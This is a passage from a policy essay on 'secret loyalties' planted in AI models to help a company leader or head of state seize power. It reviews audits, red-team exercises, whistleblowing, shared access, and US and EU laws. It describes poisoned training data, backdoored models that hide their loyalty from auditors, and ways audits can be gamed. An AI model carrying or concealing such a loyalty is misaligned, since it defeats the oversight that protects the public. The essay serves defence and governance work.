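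Contracts could impose many of these conditions, such as requiring a record of training data or forbidding anyone to change a model after its audit. Forethought considers contracts a particularly promising way for companies and governments to share power, because they can give each side a veto over dangerous uses and don't require a new law. But a company and a head of state plotting together could agree to a bad contract, so legislators would need to see it too.

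### Whistleblowers and shared access

Employees may know about a plot long before a test can detect it. Forethought wants them to have secure ways to report it and protection from retaliation. Planting a loyalty may be legal, so the protection shouldn't require employees to prove that someone broke the law. It should also cover contractors, who write some of the post-training data.

Whistleblower protections become less useful as AI replaces the people who might blow the whistle. Forethought suggests that AI systems could take over part of the whistleblower's role by alerting independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. This is a useful safeguard against open misuse but less reliable against a secret loyalty, because a model loyal to the plotter wouldn't report him. A false alarm could also cause serious trouble for an innocent person, so somebody would have to investigate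 before acting on a report.

Sharing access to strong models prevents a few people from having abilities that nobody else can match. Forethought would decide this separately for each kind of ability:

- Most people should have access to AI that is good at strategy. If that is too dangerous, the developer should at least share it with its employees and board, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.
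- People who protect critical systems should get strong hacking abilities before anyone else does.
- Employees and auditors should have access to AI that can do AI research, so that nobody can build a loyalty too sophisticated for them to find.
- Military abilities should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee them.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its powerful Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June. These organisations can use the model to defend themselves. But Anthropic chose them, and using the model doesn't give them the training data or weights they would need to look for a hidden loyalty. A few well-equipped auditors would be more useful for that than hundreds of customers.

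Forethought also warns against putting all advanced AI development into one project. Outsiders would have no equally capable models to check it with, and one secret loyalty could spread to every AI system the government uses. If a government centralised development anyway, Forethought would want legislators, courts and preferably allied countries to oversee it, and several organisations to sell access to its models. A single project might guard its weights better against foreign spies, but that benefit would not justify the added risk if the main danger came from the person in charge.

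### The four recommendations of *AI Integrity*

Banerjee and Aarne make four recommendations to the US government, the first of which is to organise red-team exercises at AI companies. They would model these on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American infrastructure and military networks. The weaknesses the team found led to changes that eventually produced US Cyber Command.

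Intelligence agencies and private security firms would divide the work of testing AI companies' defenses, because few people are expert at both breaking into networks and corrupting models. The agencies would try to get into the companies' systems. The firms would start with some access and try to subvert a model, using a copy of the training system to avoid ruining a real one. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for companies with large federal contracts.

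Their second proposal is a set of voluntary security standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These would have three levels, based on the attacker's resources:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate people | Maximum budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Criminal groups, terrorists and disgruntled employees | 10 | $1 million |
| **2** | Many foreign intelligence services | 100 | $10 million |
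| **3** | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | About $1 billion |

This scale works well for hackers but has no obvious place for a chief executive, who may be able to do with one instruction what would cost a foreign state hundreds of millions of dollars. A company could reach the third level against spies and still fail to stop its own leader, so the standards would need a separate test of what the most senior people can do alone.

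The third recommendation is the information-sharing centre for AI developers and national security agencies. A White House plan already proposes a similar centre, but only for critical industries that use AI. Banerjee and Aarne want the centre to include the companies that build the models. They also want an exemption from competition law, which might otherwise discourage companies from telling competitors about a poisoning attack. Finally, they want government research agencies to hire three programme managers, who would fund work on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and using models that may be compromised.

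Banerjee and Aarne designed these measures largely with foreign attackers in mind, and they would probably help most against them. A home government would run several of the defences itself. Its intelligence agencies would learn how to break into each company, and their findings would be classified. Congress, including members of the opposition, should therefore receive the findings too.

### Do existing laws and promises cover it?

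The table lists the main European and US laws and agreements that addressed the safety of advanced models by December 2026.

| Measure | Legal force | What it asks of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Binding | A public summary of training content, plus risk assessment and cybersecurity for the most capable models |
| **EU code of practice** | Voluntary for companies, which commit by signing | Safety and security reports to the EU's AI Office |
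| **California's SB 53** | Binding | A published safety framework and transparency reports |
| **US executive order, June 2026** | Voluntary for companies | A month of government access before a model's release |
| **White House accord, September 2026** | Voluntary | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, outside assessment and a board committee |

The training summary the EU requires is too general to reveal a planted loyalty. It can show that a company used public code, but it won't identify 250 poisoned files. The cybersecurity duty is more relevant because a company has to consider who can alter its model in order to protect it properly. Neither duty requires the complete, tamper-proof record in Plan A.

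California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, addresses the problem more directly. It requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by people inside or outside the company. That covers a rogue engineer who edits a stored model, but it leaves a gap because a chief executive may be the person who authorises changes. Protecting the weights also doesn't protect the training data. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

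Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed rules largely fail to make companies disclose specific information about how much of their AI research they have handed over to AI, or let government assessors or embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) examine this. This gap also matters for secret loyalties, because the more work a company hands over to AI, the fewer people would see an improper order. In September, California approved a law on independent verification organisations, which could eventually give outsiders a regular role. In November, a California agency recommended making companies report how autonomously AI does their research.

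The June order gives the US government a chance to test a model for a month before the public gets it. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is enough to run millions of automated test conversations. But the government would be examining a finished model, possibly without its training data. It might never see a model that the company uses only internally, and such a model could pass a loyalty on to the one the government tests.

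President Trump signed a White House accord on AI with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The text quoted there commits each company to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during both training and deployment. It gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples but does not mention secret loyalties.

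An auditor could reasonably read "alignment" to include loyalty. But the accord's stated aim is for a company's technology to behave "as intended", and a model loyal to the chief executive might be doing what he intended. The accord's most useful part is therefore the independent board committee, which is supposed to receive reports from internal and outside auditors and make sure the company fixes any problems. If the chief executive didn't choose its members, the committee could ask questions he doesn't want asked.

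The accord leaves the quality of the outside assessment to the companies. It creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document and a light approach that the president called "self-policing". The signatories are heads of AI companies and a head of state, the people Forethought most wants to restrain. They may have signed in good faith, but a promise they can withdraw shouldn't be the main safeguard against them.

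Embedded evaluators could do more, because they might watch a model's training instead of receiving only the finished model. Pistillo and colleagues cite interest from AI companies, the White House and California. To check for secret loyalties, the evaluators would need to see the training data, the code, the approvals and the models that the company uses internally. They would also need to know that the company had shown them everything.

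An evaluator who works by invitation may find that the scope of the work shrinks, as it did when METR examined the pace of AI research at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues call this the most extensive independent assessment so far, but say that the published version left out most of the decisive evidence. A planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety also dropped out of the assessment midway. METR wasn't looking for secret loyalties, but someone plotting to install one would have a stronger reason than most to limit what an evaluator examines.

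### Cost

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their security measures would greatly reduce productivity, and they want research into making the measures easier to use. Forethought adds that a power-seeking leader can more easily remove a cumbersome safeguard, since he can truthfully say that it gets in the way of work.

Human approval may delay AI development proportionally more as AI takes over AI research, which is also when approval matters most. A two-day review adds 2 per cent to a 100-day development cycle, but 20 per cent if AI shortens the cycle to ten days. A company that skipped the review could gain on competitors that kept it, so voluntary rules are likely to come under the most pressure at that stage. A rule that applied to every leading company would reduce that pressure, though not the competition with companies in other countries.

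Companies can adopt safeguards in stages. Preventing swaps, storing fingerprints outside the company and removing executives' access to training data should cost relatively little. Recording every piece of data and vetting its origin is harder, especially when models generate much of it during training. The three cheaper measures would move a company that already audits its models from Plan C to Plan B, and they would be worth having even if nobody ever tried to plant a loyalty.

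### Secrecy and published audits

Companies need to protect trade secrets, and militaries need to protect information about their weapons. Forethought accepts that the public can't see everything, but wants several independent groups to see what is withheld, including employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and expert auditors. An auditor could also confirm that a redaction hides a real secret and not an embarrassing result. Giving more people access creates more chances for leaks, but for most information about loyalties, that seems a smaller risk than letting the organization under suspicion decide who can see it.

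Publishing an audit can help an attacker prepare for the tests it describes. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results of red-team exercises and sharing only anonymised lessons with other companies. They would also keep the details of data filters secret and divide knowledge among teams so that no insider understood the whole system. They concede that dividing knowledge this way reduces productivity and leaves power with the few people who know the system. A chief executive may be able to demand the details anyway.

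Tests are harder to game if the auditor chooses them after the company has stored a fingerprint of the model with an outside party. An attacker couldn't then adjust the model to pass the tests without changing the fingerprint. The auditor could publish the general method, the amount of access and the result, but keep the questions private for later use. Davidson similarly suggests letting defenders move last in research to give them some advantage. Defenders would soon lose that advantage if they reused the same questions on every new model, or if an insider learned the questions in advance.

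Secrecy about methods also hinders science. If nobody publishes how well an audit works, other companies can't improve it and governments can't judge whether it is good. Researchers can publish an audit's detection rates on purpose-built test models without explaining how to plant a loyalty.

### Leaders who remove the safeguards

The hardest objection is that powerful leaders can dismantle safeguards on their way to taking power. Forethought concedes this but argues that no one person can remove some safeguards, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, and that others become harder to remove once people understand why they exist. It also argues that many of the people it worries about are opportunists who might never consider a coup if safeguards denied them the opportunity.

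This is persuasive for a company leader who faces an independent government, because he can't repeal a law or delete a fingerprint that somebody else holds. It is less persuasive for a head of state, who may be able to replace the officials who oversee AI companies, change the terms of government contracts or withdraw an executive order. Some proposals would give the executive branch new powers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary use emergency authority over AI, according to Pistillo and colleagues. That authority might stop a dangerous company, but a president could also misuse it to control a company.

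Safeguards can still be useful after a leader removes them, as long as other people notice. If a chief executive exempts himself from the approval rules, or a president cancels an independent audit of military AI, employees, legislators and judges have a warning they would otherwise lack. To make the warning harder to miss, companies and agencies could be required to report any such change to several outside bodies before it takes effect. A delay of 30 days would give opponents time to object while the safeguard was still working, but it would help only if a court or legislature could make the leader wait.
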